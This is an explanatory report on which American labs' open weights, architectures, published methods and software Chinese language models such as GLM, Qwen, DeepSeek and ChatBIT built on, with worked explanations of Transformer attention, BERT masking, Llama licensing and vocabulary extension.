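# Which US labs supplied the open weights and recipes Chinese AI models were built on

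## What can one lab take from another?

The developers of China's best-known large language models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM), have all drawn on work that American labs made public. It is harder to say how much they took and from whom, partly because "built on" can mean many things. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that many Chinese labs at first built on Llama, a model family that Meta offered for download, and on its architecture. Little more than two years after ChatGPT appeared, China's best models no longer relied on American-trained ones. Using Llama's trained weights saves a lab far more work than using only its architecture.

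### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, essentially a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The architecture is the network's design: how many layers it has, how large they are and how they connect. An architecture produces gibberish until its weights are trained. Nearly all current models use some version of the Transformer, an architecture Google researchers published in 2017. Its "attention" mechanism lets the network pick out the parts of a text that matter most for the word it is processing.

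Training starts with text, which a program called a tokenizer cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the network predicts each next token across trillions of tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. For the leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing such a system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

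Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning, or post-training, makes it a useful one. The developer trains the model on example answers and then usually applies reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer can supply the reward instead.

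The last step is release, when a developer can either keep the weights on its own computers and sell access or publish them for download as open weights. *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, notes that open weights usually come without the training code or data, so outsiders can build on such a model but cannot recreate it.

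*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, trained a mid-sized model with 32 billion parameters on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips. Training took about 56 days, roughly 47 for pretraining and nine for post-training, and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

A hypothetical lab with 1,000 such chips and a team that collects and cleans Chinese and English text could train a model like Olmo 3 in about eight weeks if it already knew exactly what to do. Finding out what to do takes much longer. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and in roughly the following year 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of that of MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The rest went on experiments,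 generating training data and models that were never released. Similarly, going by the figures in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the final runs of the whole Olmo 3 family account for around a sixth of the project's carbon emissions. At the three companies' ratios, the hypothetical lab would need eight to twenty months on the same chips for the whole programme, including the eight-week final run. This is a crude estimate, but it separates the final run from the search that comes before it, and borrowing can reduce the computing needed for either.

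### Six things to borrow

A lab can take six things from another: trained weights, an architecture, a published method, software, the outputs of a finished model, and the knowledge that a result is possible.

Weights save a lab the most work. A download gives it the result of a completed pretraining run, along with the architecture and tokenizer. The lab can start fine-tuning the same day, or it can first do continued pretraining, which means training the downloaded weights further on text it chooses. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, gives the example of Llama-SEA-LION, a 70-billion-parameter Llama adapted for Southeast Asian languages. Its continued pretraining used 200 billion tokens and about 76,000 chip-hours. The 1,000-chip lab could do that in a little over three days, compared with eight weeks for Olmo 3, a model less than half the size.

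But a lab that starts from another lab's weights has not learned to do pretraining. As the non-profit research group EleutherAI pointed out in a post on Chinese borrowing, Meta disclosed almost nothing about the data behind Llama 2 and did not release the code or infrastructure used to train it. A lab that wants a larger or newer base model must therefore wait for its supplier to release one or learn to pretrain one itself. It also inherits the supplier's licence terms, and perhaps a tokenizer that splits Chinese text into inefficiently small pieces. Its model becomes part of the supplier's lineage, the chain of earlier models from which its weights descend.

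An architecture gives a lab much less than weights do, though press reports have confused the two. It fits in a short file and contains nothing learned from text. Copying one saves a lab the search for a design that trains reliably at scale, which hardly any lab repeats. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a manual from Hugging Face, which runs the main download site for open models, advises labs to start from a proven design. It cites the first Qwen models, which started from Llama's architecture, and Kimi K2, which started from that of DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model. American labs do the same. Olmo 3, for example, is a Transformer, and its tokenizer derives from one of OpenAI's.

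The imaginary lab that copies a design still has to do all eight weeks of training, and its data team still has to find trillions of tokens. The result counts as trained from scratch because the weights started out random. Who deserves the credit depends a good deal on who did the data work. Hugging Face calls data curation by far the most influential part of the work, and EleutherAI names training data as the main reason models differ.

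The third thing a lab can take is a published method, or recipe, which describes how to train a model in enough detail for another lab to follow. RLHF and scaling laws both became public in this form. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data or its computing budget, so a lab doesn't have to train models at many sizes to find the right one. In principle, a good recipe reduces the search, which is the larger of the lab's two costs.

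How much a lab saves in practice by having another lab's paper is uncertain. The cleanest test is Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI described in 2020. Meta released its version, OPT-175B, in 2022. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from that year, estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on the final run and $49 million on all computing, including trial and error. It estimates that Meta spent $1.7 million and $6 million. Meta's total was about an eighth of OpenAI's, but chips had improved a great deal in between. The final run made up a little over a quarter of Meta's total, hardly a larger share than OpenAI's. The estimates have wide margins of error, but taken at face value they suggest that having the paper did not spare Meta most of the experimenting.

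Newer spending figures are mostly inconclusive. If followers could skip the search, their final runs should take a larger share of spending than a leader's do. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and that MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, the largest of which has a very uncertain cost. A recipe also needs retuning whenever the base model changes. Ettinger and colleagues had their own recipe, developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, but they still tried four learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the weights) side by side in one post-training stage, using 1,024 chips for 36 hours. The imaginary lab would have to do much the same with anyone's recipe.

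Software directly saves engineers' time more than chip time. The two leading frameworks for building neural networks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, both came from American companies. A lab could write its own code, but MERICS judges that a framework is much faster, and easier to move to new chips. A training system runs on top of the framework and splits one model across hundreds of chips. One such system, Megatron-LM, has about 269,000 lines of code. NVIDIA wrote it, and Moonshot used it for Kimi K2. Efficient code also shortens training. Olmo 3's training software achieved about 41% of the chips' theoretical maximum performance, and at half that efficiency, its seven weeks of pretraining would have taken fourteen. A lab that takes another's software still has to keep its own cluster running and catch its own bugs. Hugging Face, for example, had to restart the training of SmolLM3, a small model,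 after a trillion tokens.

The fifth thing a lab can take is the output of a finished model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it works even when the stronger model's weights are secret. It saves part of the cost of post-training. Some researchers have fine-tuned capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers a low-confidence guess that a follower can get close to a leading model's broad abilities with several times less compute. The follower needs a decent base model for distillation to help, and it will probably have to run large-scale reinforcement learning itself to get strong reasoning.

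The last thing a lab can take from another is the knowledge that something can be done at all. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has a breakthrough, others know the effort can pay off and put their resources into repeating it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several labs had their own within months, although OpenAI had said little about how it worked. GPT-3 had a similar effect, and Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about what it could do as the factor that most sped up its imitators, ahead of donated computing and open-source tools. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but they seem to have lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful. Rethink Priorities estimates that if the papers had not been published, it would have taken another six months before anyone else built a comparable model,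 with a plausible range of one to eighteen months.

The 1,000-chip lab could be ruined by committing its whole cluster to an untested idea for two months, but doing the same for an idea that a rival has already shown to work is an ordinary business decision. The lab still has to do all the work itself. This kind of influence is also hard to trace. Weights and code leave marks that an outsider can look for, and papers get cited, but merely seeing a demonstration leaves no such evidence.

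### The suppliers

Four American companies that were not founded to work on AI safety supplied much of this material. Meta released the Llama weights and started PyTorch. Google developed the Transformer and TensorFlow. Microsoft wrote DeepSpeed, another system for training across many chips, and has run a research lab in Beijing since 1998. NVIDIA makes the chips that most of this training runs on and much of the software that drives them. Universities such as Stanford and Berkeley contributed methods and tools, as did non-profits such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI.

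Three more suppliers are safety-motivated labs, meaning that their founders gave the safety of advanced AI as a reason for building it. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit, and Anthropic in 2021 by former OpenAI staff. The label refers only to the founders' stated motive, not to how a lab has behaved since. It applies to the lab rather than to individual pieces of work, so a speech recogniser from OpenAI counts the same as a paper on human feedback.

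The label is contested for OpenAI. Its 2022 tax filing, quoted by the Fletcher School at Tufts University, gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 filing, released in November 2025, the mission is only that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. Fortune (2026) connects the change with OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company and reports concern that safety will now come second to earnings. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) used public tax records to put the wording from every filing since 2016 in sequence. Doubts about the label date back at least to 2019, when OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. Still, much of what Chinese labs took from OpenAI's publications dates from 2022 or earlier, before the conversion and the new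 wording. Readers who think OpenAI never deserved the label can move it into the other group without changing the record of what it supplied.

DeepMind is a US lab only by ownership, since it is based in London and Google bought it in 2014. It published under its own name until April 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain, the company's Californian research group, which developed the Transformer. Papers from before the merger belong to either DeepMind or Google, and later Google DeepMind papers belong to both categories.

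Credit for a piece of work goes to the organisation that employed its authors when they published it, and credit for a joint paper goes to all of their employers. GPT-3 is therefore credited to OpenAI, although several of its authors later founded Anthropic. Parts of Llama 2's design are credited to organisations other than Meta. Its method for tracking the position of each word, rotary embeddings, came from the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology in 2021, so a Chinese lab that copied the method from Llama was using a Chinese invention. Llama 2 also places a stabilising step earlier in each layer. Several groups proposed that change, including one made up of Chinese academics and researchers at Microsoft's Beijing lab, so credit for that group's paper goes to both Microsoft and the academics' institutions.

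## What did Google's published research supply?

Google supplied the design that nearly all Chinese language models still use in some form. In 2018 it released the weights of a model trained on Chinese text, and researchers in Harbin built on them directly. None of this work came from DeepMind, so it counts as Google's rather than a safety-motivated lab's.

### How the Transformer works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a network designed for machine translation. Six of the eight authors gave a Google address, and the other two had done their work at Google. Most leading translation systems of the time were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary as they go. Each step depends on the one before, which wastes chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. The Transformer processes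 all the words of a training sentence together.

It starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original model. An attention layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of context the token needs, the key encodes what kind of context it provides, and the value is the content that other tokens receive from it. To update one token, the model compares its query with every key and then averages the values, with the most weight on the best matches. For all tokens at once, the calculation is

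$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

In the sentence "The lamp fell and it broke", a model might update the vector for "it" using only "lamp", "fell" and "it" itself. The query for "it" might be (2, 1, 0, 1), and the keys might be (2, 0, 1, 0) for "lamp", (0, 2, 0, 0) for "fell" and (0, 0, 1, 0) for "it". The model multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products to get scores of 4, 2 and 0. Because each key has four numbers, it divides the scores by √4 to get 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are (10, 0) for "lamp", (0, 10) for "fell" and (0, 0) for "it", the weighted average is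 (6.7, 2.4), so the new vector for "it" consists mostly of information from "lamp".

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ helps training. Without it, "lamp" would get a weight of 0.87 in the example. In a real model the keys are longer and the raw scores larger, so softmax would often put almost all the weight on one word. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this leaves the training algorithm with hardly any signal for adjusting the model's parameters.

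Each layer of the original model runs eight of these calculations, called attention "heads", in parallel, each with its own matrices, and joins the results. Different heads learn different relations between words. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, expanding its vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, setting negative values to zero and shrinking the vector back to 512. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the model also adds sine and cosine values to each token's vector to mark its position.

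The translation model has two stacks of six layers each, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the source sentence, and each word can draw on the words before and after it. The decoder writes the translation, and each word can draw only on earlier ones. Most chat models use only the decoder, an arrangement OpenAI established with its GPT models.

On a standard English-to-German test, the larger model scored 28.4, two points above the best earlier system, with less than a third of the training computation. Training took three and a half days on eight chips. But attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Several later changes, including some Chinese ones, were meant to reduce the computation needed for long texts.

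### BERT and its Chinese weights

A year later, Google researchers used the encoder alone to build a general-purpose model for reading text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia by hiding words and having the model predict them from the text on both sides. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. Of every 15 picked, it replaces an average of 12 with a blank marker, swaps one or two for random words and leaves one or two unchanged. The model must predict the original word in all 15 places. The swapped and unchanged words help prepare the model for ordinary text, which never contains the blank marker. BERT also learned to judge whether one sentence followed another in the original text.

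BERT is easy to adapt, though it can't write essays. A developer adds one small output layer and fine-tunes the whole model on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Starting from the pretrained weights, Devlin and colleagues could reproduce all their results in at most an hour on a single Google AI chip. On GLUE, a set of English language tests, the larger version of BERT scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT.

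Google published the code and the weights, and in November 2018 it posted a 12-layer Chinese version, so a Chinese university group could skip pretraining and work directly on its own task. Google's Chinese vocabulary treats each character as a separate token, and *CPM* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier Chinese models usually adopted it.

### From BERT to GLM-130B in China

Baidu had its own version of BERT within months. *ERNIE* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used BERT's architecture and its method of hiding words, but Baidu trained its own weights. The researchers matched the smaller BERT's dimensions so that they could compare the two models. They used their own vocabulary and trained on text from Baidu's encyclopedia, news service and discussion forum, as well as Chinese Wikipedia.

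Baidu's researchers mainly changed what to hide, choosing whole phrases and names so that the model would have to work out "J. K. Rowling" from the rest of the sentence. If a model sees "Harry" and a blank, it can fill in "Potter" without learning anything about the books. ERNIE beat Google's Chinese BERT on all five of the researchers' Chinese tests, usually by about a percentage point.

To measure the effect of the new masking, Sun and colleagues trained versions of ERNIE on a tenth of their data and tested them on whether one sentence follows logically from another. Hiding single characters gave 76.8% accuracy, and hiding phrases and names as well gave 77.6%. Using all the data raised this to 78.4%. The new masking and the tenfold increase in data therefore each added 0.8 points, and both were Baidu's contributions.

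The clearest case of reused weights before ChatGPT came from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the speech-technology company iFlytek. In *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT*, Cui, Che and colleagues (2019) started with Google's Chinese BERT weights and continued pretraining them on Chinese Wikipedia. They described the result as a patch rather than a new model. They used Google's data-preparation script, trained on Google's cloud chips and thanked a Google research programme for support.

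Cui and colleagues adapted for Chinese a change that Google had just made to the English BERT. The Chinese word for "model", 模型, has two characters. Google's Chinese BERT might hide only the first, which is then easy to guess from the second. Cui and colleagues used a Harbin program to find word boundaries and hid both characters together. They note that Baidu had published a similar idea before Google released its whole-word version.

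The gains were small, with the score on a Chinese reading test rising from 87.0 to 87.4. Dai, Li and colleagues later trained three Chinese BERTs at Tencent and Fudan University, one with character masking, one with whole-word masking and one with both (*Is Whole Word Masking Always Better for Chinese BERT?*, 2022). The three performed about equally well on sentence-level tasks, so most of what made the Harbin model useful was probably already in Google's weights.

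After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Chinese labs turned to models that generate text. They could not use GPT-3's weights, because OpenAI kept them private. Following GPT-3's example, Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) built CPM, a left-to-right model with 2.6 billion parameters. It used Google's Transformer architecture, in a layout similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-2. They trained it from scratch on 100 gigabytes of Chinese text, which took two weeks on 64 NVIDIA chips. They also built a vocabulary that includes whole Chinese words, rather than following the convention of one token per character.

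Huawei's PanGu-α was far larger, with up to 200 billion parameters. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) followed GPT-3 in choosing a left-to-right Transformer, and trained it on Huawei's own chips and software. They added a "query layer" at the top of the network, which uses the position of the next word as its query to gather the information needed to predict that word. They also copied GPT-3's use of a classifier to score documents and discard poor ones, as one step in cutting nearly 80 terabytes of raw text to 1.1. Huawei thus took the architecture and part of the recipe, but supplied the weights, the data pipeline and the chips.

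The GLM series, which became Zhipu's main line, departed further from the American models in its training method. *GLM* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2021) kept BERT's English vocabulary, training text and the dimensions of its two sizes, but trained new weights on a different task. The model had to fill in blanks of unknown length, writing the missing words in order and using the text on both sides. Google's T5 had already used a similar task. GLM shuffles the order of the blanks and gives each token two position numbers, one for the blank's place in the text and one for the token's place within the blank. With the same text and dimensions as BERT, it scored about five points higher on a set of English comprehension tests. Most of the paper's authors were at Tsinghua and BAAI, and one, Zhilin Yang, later founded Moonshot.

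In 2022 Tsinghua and Zhipu scaled the idea up to 130 billion parameters. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, took the width of the network, 12,288 numbers per token, from GPT-3, and designed the rest to suit the 768 NVIDIA chips they could use for 60 days. The published designs they tried were hard to get working at that size. More than 30 preliminary runs failed, and they spent months dealing with sudden jumps in the training error. Part of the fix, which came from CogView, a Chinese image-generation model, was to shrink the adjustments to the network's first layer to a tenth of their size.

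Zhipu's GLM-130B used rotary position embeddings and a gated feed-forward network, two components that people now associate with Llama. Zhipu had them running in May 2022, nine months before Meta released the first Llama, so at least one leading Chinese developer took them from the research literature rather than from Meta.

### Who published the parts of a 2023 model

By 2023 most new language models, including Llama 2, combined the Transformer with the same small set of refinements. Google published several of those refinements, but not all.

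SwiGLU changes the feed-forward network. The original version multiplies a token's vector by one matrix, sets negative numbers to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, added a third matrix, whose output acts as a set of dimmer switches on the first:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\big(\text{Swish}(xW)\otimes xV\big)W_2$$

Swish is a smooth alternative to cutting off negative numbers, and $\otimes$ means multiplying two lists number by number. Shazeer, who worked at Google, made the matrices smaller so that the total size stayed the same, and trained models to fill in missing text. The error measure fell from 1.677 to 1.636, so the model was choosing among about 4% fewer plausible options at each word. The gain was modest but required no extra computation. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition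 Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons as poorly understood. The gating idea came from a 2016 paper by researchers at Facebook, so Meta also contributed to this part.

Google also published both of the common ways to reduce the memory attention needs when a model is in use. A model that writes text one token at a time stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and rereads them at every step. A model with 64 heads has 64 sets to reread. In *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019), Shazeer introduced multi-query attention, in which all the heads share one set. This is much faster but can make the model worse. In *GQA* (2023), Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues gave each group of heads its own set, so a model with 64 heads in eight groups stores an eighth as much. They found that quality stayed close to that of full attention, at nearly the speed of multi-query attention. They could also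 convert an existing model using 5% of its original pretraining computation.

Rotary position embedding is Chinese. Google's original model added position information to each token's vector. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021), written at Zhuiyi Technology in Shenzhen, rotated the queries and keys instead. A vector of two numbers can be pictured as an arrow on a page. If the angle is 10 degrees per position, the model turns a query at position 7 by 70 degrees and a key at position 4 by 40. The score between them depends on the 30-degree difference, so it reflects how far apart the two words are and stays the same if both move 100 places further on. For longer vectors, the method splits the numbers into pairs and turns each pair at its own speed, with speeds based on those of Google's sine waves. The method reached Llama by way of EleutherAI, an American non-profit that helped to popularise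 it in the West.

Every layer adds its result to its input, and a normalisation step keeps the numbers in a manageable range. The 2017 paper describes normalising after the addition. Pre-normalisation instead normalises the input before it enters attention or the feed-forward network. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), the joint Chinese and Microsoft paper mentioned earlier, showed mathematically why this helps. In the original order, the first adjustments near the top of the network are very large, so training is unstable unless it begins slowly. The paper calls the new order "recently proposed", so it was explaining an existing idea. According to EleutherAI, Google's team had used pre-normalisation for the original Transformer and reported it inconsistently.

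*A Survey of Transformers* (2021) notes that the original order usually gives better results than pre-normalisation if training succeeds. The GLM-130B team went back to a modified form of the original order after pre-normalisation failed in its test runs, though the larger PanGu-α had used pre-normalisation.

RMSNorm, a faster form of the same normalisation step, came from the universities of Edinburgh and Zurich, not from Google or the United States. The standard version shifts a list of numbers so that its average is zero and then rescales it. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) dropped the shift. Models with this change performed about as well and ran 7% to 64% faster, depending on the model.

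Mixture-of-experts layers were rare in the open models of 2023 but have since become standard in the largest ones. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), a Google Brain paper, replaced one large network with up to thousands of smaller "experts" and a gate that picks a handful of them for each input. The layer's output is the weighted sum $y=\sum_i G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$, where $E_i$ is an expert and $G(x)_i$ is the weight the gate gives it. Most of the weights are zero, and the model skips the experts with zero weight, so it can hold many times more parameters without a matching increase in computation. Shazeer was again the lead author, and he also proposed the attention formula in the Transformer paper.

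### What Chinese models have kept

Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, keeps nearly all of the 2023 parts. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) cites Alibaba's report for the use of SwiGLU in the dense models, meaning those without experts. The dense models also use grouped-query attention, rotary positions and RMSNorm in the pre-normalisation order. Rotary positions remain common well beyond Alibaba. Chen, Yue and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, call them a core component of modern Transformers in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (2026). They rewrote the method to run faster on AI chips without changing the mathematics.

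DeepSeek changed more. In 2024 it replaced grouped-query attention with its own multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short vector per token and stores little else. It also redesigned the mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 small experts in most layers and uses eight of them for each token, plus a separate expert that processes every token. DeepSeek kept rotary positions, SwiGLU and RMSNorm. Moonshot based Kimi K2 on this design in 2025, adopting both DeepSeek's changes and the parts it had kept.

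The most recent replacements aim to reduce the computation needed for long texts. DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, quickly scores earlier tokens and applies full attention only to the 2,048 that score highest. Z.ai adopted this method for GLM-5 in 2026. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, three quarters of the layers replace standard attention with a recurrent method that keeps a running summary. That method came from researchers at MIT and NVIDIA, so Alibaba replaced a Google component with another American one.

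## Which Chinese models used Llama's weights, and which only its design?

Several Chinese groups downloaded Llama's weights in 2023 and trained them further on Chinese text. Alibaba, Baichuan and other leading developers used Llama's design but trained their own weights, and by that autumn their models performed much better than Llama in Chinese.

### What Meta released, and on what terms

Meta released the first version of Llama, then spelled LLaMA, on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered the weights for noncommercial research only and said it would approve applicants case by case. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta did not deny the leak and appeared to be filing takedown requests, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. That June,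 two US senators complained to Mark Zuckerberg that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. From March 2023, a Chinese lab could therefore get the weights without asking Meta, though it had no licence to sell what it built with them.

Llama 2 followed on 18 July 2023, and this time Meta allowed commercial use. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* required any company with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release to request a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Companies that passed the limit later were unaffected. Tencent, whose WeChat app had well over a billion users, would have had to request a licence, but a start-up like Baichuan would not.

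Meta also barred users from improving any other large language model with Llama 2 or its outputs, except models derived from Llama 2. A Chinese company could fine-tune Llama 2 and sell the result, but it could not use Llama 2 to generate training data for a model not derived from it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that he thought Meta wanted a little control over who used the model and for what. An attached policy banned military uses and espionage.

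When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it dropped the license's ban on using Llama to improve other models, as a line-by-line comparison in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows. Anyone who distributed a model trained with Llama still had to start the model's name with "Llama", and the new license extended this rule to models trained on Llama's outputs.

### How to teach Llama Chinese

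The first LLaMA could understand some Chinese but wrote it badly, because Meta had trained it mostly on English. In *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, Cui, Yang and Yao (2023) adapted the weights to fix this, much as Cui had earlier done with Google's Chinese BERT. Their project is usually called Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca.

They began with the tokenizer. LLaMA's had 32,000 entries, only a few hundred of them Chinese. It broke any character it lacked into bytes, and a Chinese character usually takes three. One of their examples is a 28-character sentence about artificial intelligence. LLaMA's tokenizer had 25 of the characters, including punctuation, and split the other three into three bytes each. With a marker for the start of the text, that makes 35 tokens.

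Cui and colleagues trained a second tokenizer with 20,000 entries on Chinese text and merged its list with Llama's. About 2,000 entries appeared on both, so the merged list had 49,953. The sentence now takes 16 tokens, because 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") is one token instead of four. In general, the merged tokenizer needed about half as many tokens for Chinese text as Llama's, so the model could handle twice as much of it at a time and write it twice as fast.

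The model then needed a vector for each new token. LLaMA keeps its token vectors in a table with one row per token, and each row has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version. A second table of the same size, at the output end of the network, scores each possible next token. The team added 17,953 rows to the bottom of each table and left the old rows unchanged. The new rows hold about 147 million numbers, or 2% of the model, and they weren't useful until the model had trained on text containing the new tokens.

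That was the job of continued pretraining. The team used 20 gigabytes of Chinese text, the same collection as for the Chinese BERT, and 120 gigabytes for "Plus" versions. To save computing, the team froze LLaMA's existing matrices and trained small additions to them, using a method called LoRA that came from Microsoft. A layer that used to multiply its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$ now computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

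where $A$ squeezes the input down to a few numbers (eight, in this project) and $B$ expands them again. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds 16.8 million numbers, while the matching $A$ and $B$ hold 65,536 between them. Even with the token tables included, the team trained only 2% to 6% of the parameters, on at most 48 mid-range NVIDIA chips.

Finally, they produced Chinese Alpaca by fine-tuning the models on two to four million instructions with answers. Some of this data came from Alpaca, a Stanford project that had fine-tuned LLaMA on instructions in English, and some came from ChatGPT. The project therefore drew on work from Meta, Microsoft, Stanford and OpenAI.

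Other groups used much the same method. Open-Chinese-LLaMA continued training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on Chinese text, and *Ziya2* (2023) describes a model built on Llama 2 with about 7,400 added Chinese tokens, which made encoding Chinese about 34% more efficient. The larger vocabulary probably did not make these models more capable. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) compares Chinese versions of Mixtral, a French model, with and without added tokens. Adding them cut the number of tokens needed to encode text by about a third but did not raise scores in either language.

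Adapting LLaMA's weights was cheap, but the results were mediocre. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) compared several models of about 13 billion parameters on C-Eval, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in Chinese. LLaMA scored 28.5, barely better than the 25 expected from guessing. Chinese Alpaca Plus, which was adapted from LLaMA, scored 38.8, and Baichuan's own model, trained from scratch, scored 58.1. The adapted model also seems to have lost some of what LLaMA knew. It scored 43.9 on MMLU, a similar test in English, compared with LLaMA's 46.3, and solved 12% of school mathematics problems, compared with 21%. Baichuan ran this comparison itself, and its model was newer and trained on more than twice as much text as LLaMA, but these factors are unlikely to explain all of the 19-point gap in Chinese.

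DeepSeek also used Llama's weights, though only for side products. It built its reasoning model R1 on its own base model, and in January 2025 it fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. Four of the six were Qwen models and two were Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The fine-tuning of the Llama models transferred skill from a Chinese model to American weights. Even the Llama 2 licence would have allowed this, because its ban on improving other models exempted models derived from Llama. DeepSeek named the results DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, although Meta's naming rule required "Llama" at the start of the name.

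### Which Llama did the Chinese military use?

The most controversial model built on Llama is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. Six researchers built it, some at the Chinese military's leading research body, the Academy of Military Science, and others at two civilian universities. News reports differ on which version of Llama they started from.

The Reuters story *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) named the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as ChatBIT's base and dated its release to February 2023, but Llama 2 was not released until July. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also named Llama 2, but cited Meta's February 2023 paper and a training set of one trillion tokens, both of which correspond to the first LLaMA. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (RSIS, 2025) still gives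 the base as Llama 2, repeating the error.

In the abstract of *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), ChatBIT's developers called the base model LLaMA-13B, with the first version's spelling and no "2". *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, also calls it Llama 13B. ChatBIT was almost certainly built on the first LLaMA, which Meta never offered for open download. The researchers must have either received Meta's approval or used a leaked copy, and nobody has established which.

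ChatBIT was a modest model. The team fine-tuned LLaMA on about 100,000 dialogues collected online and compared the result with Vicuna-13B, an American chatbot that is also a fine-tuned LLaMA. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. These don't measure whether the answer is true, and the questions were about military matters, which only ChatBIT had been trained on. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Pomfret and Pang that 100,000 dialogues were "a drop in the ocean".

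Other defence researchers did use Llama 2. Cheung describes a simulation by the state aircraft maker AVIC in which Llama 2 helped choose radar-jamming strategies, and the reward scores improved by 25% to 31%. Haver judges that the military has very likely also used models from Alibaba, Zhipu and others, and that it very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025.

### Qwen and Baichuan

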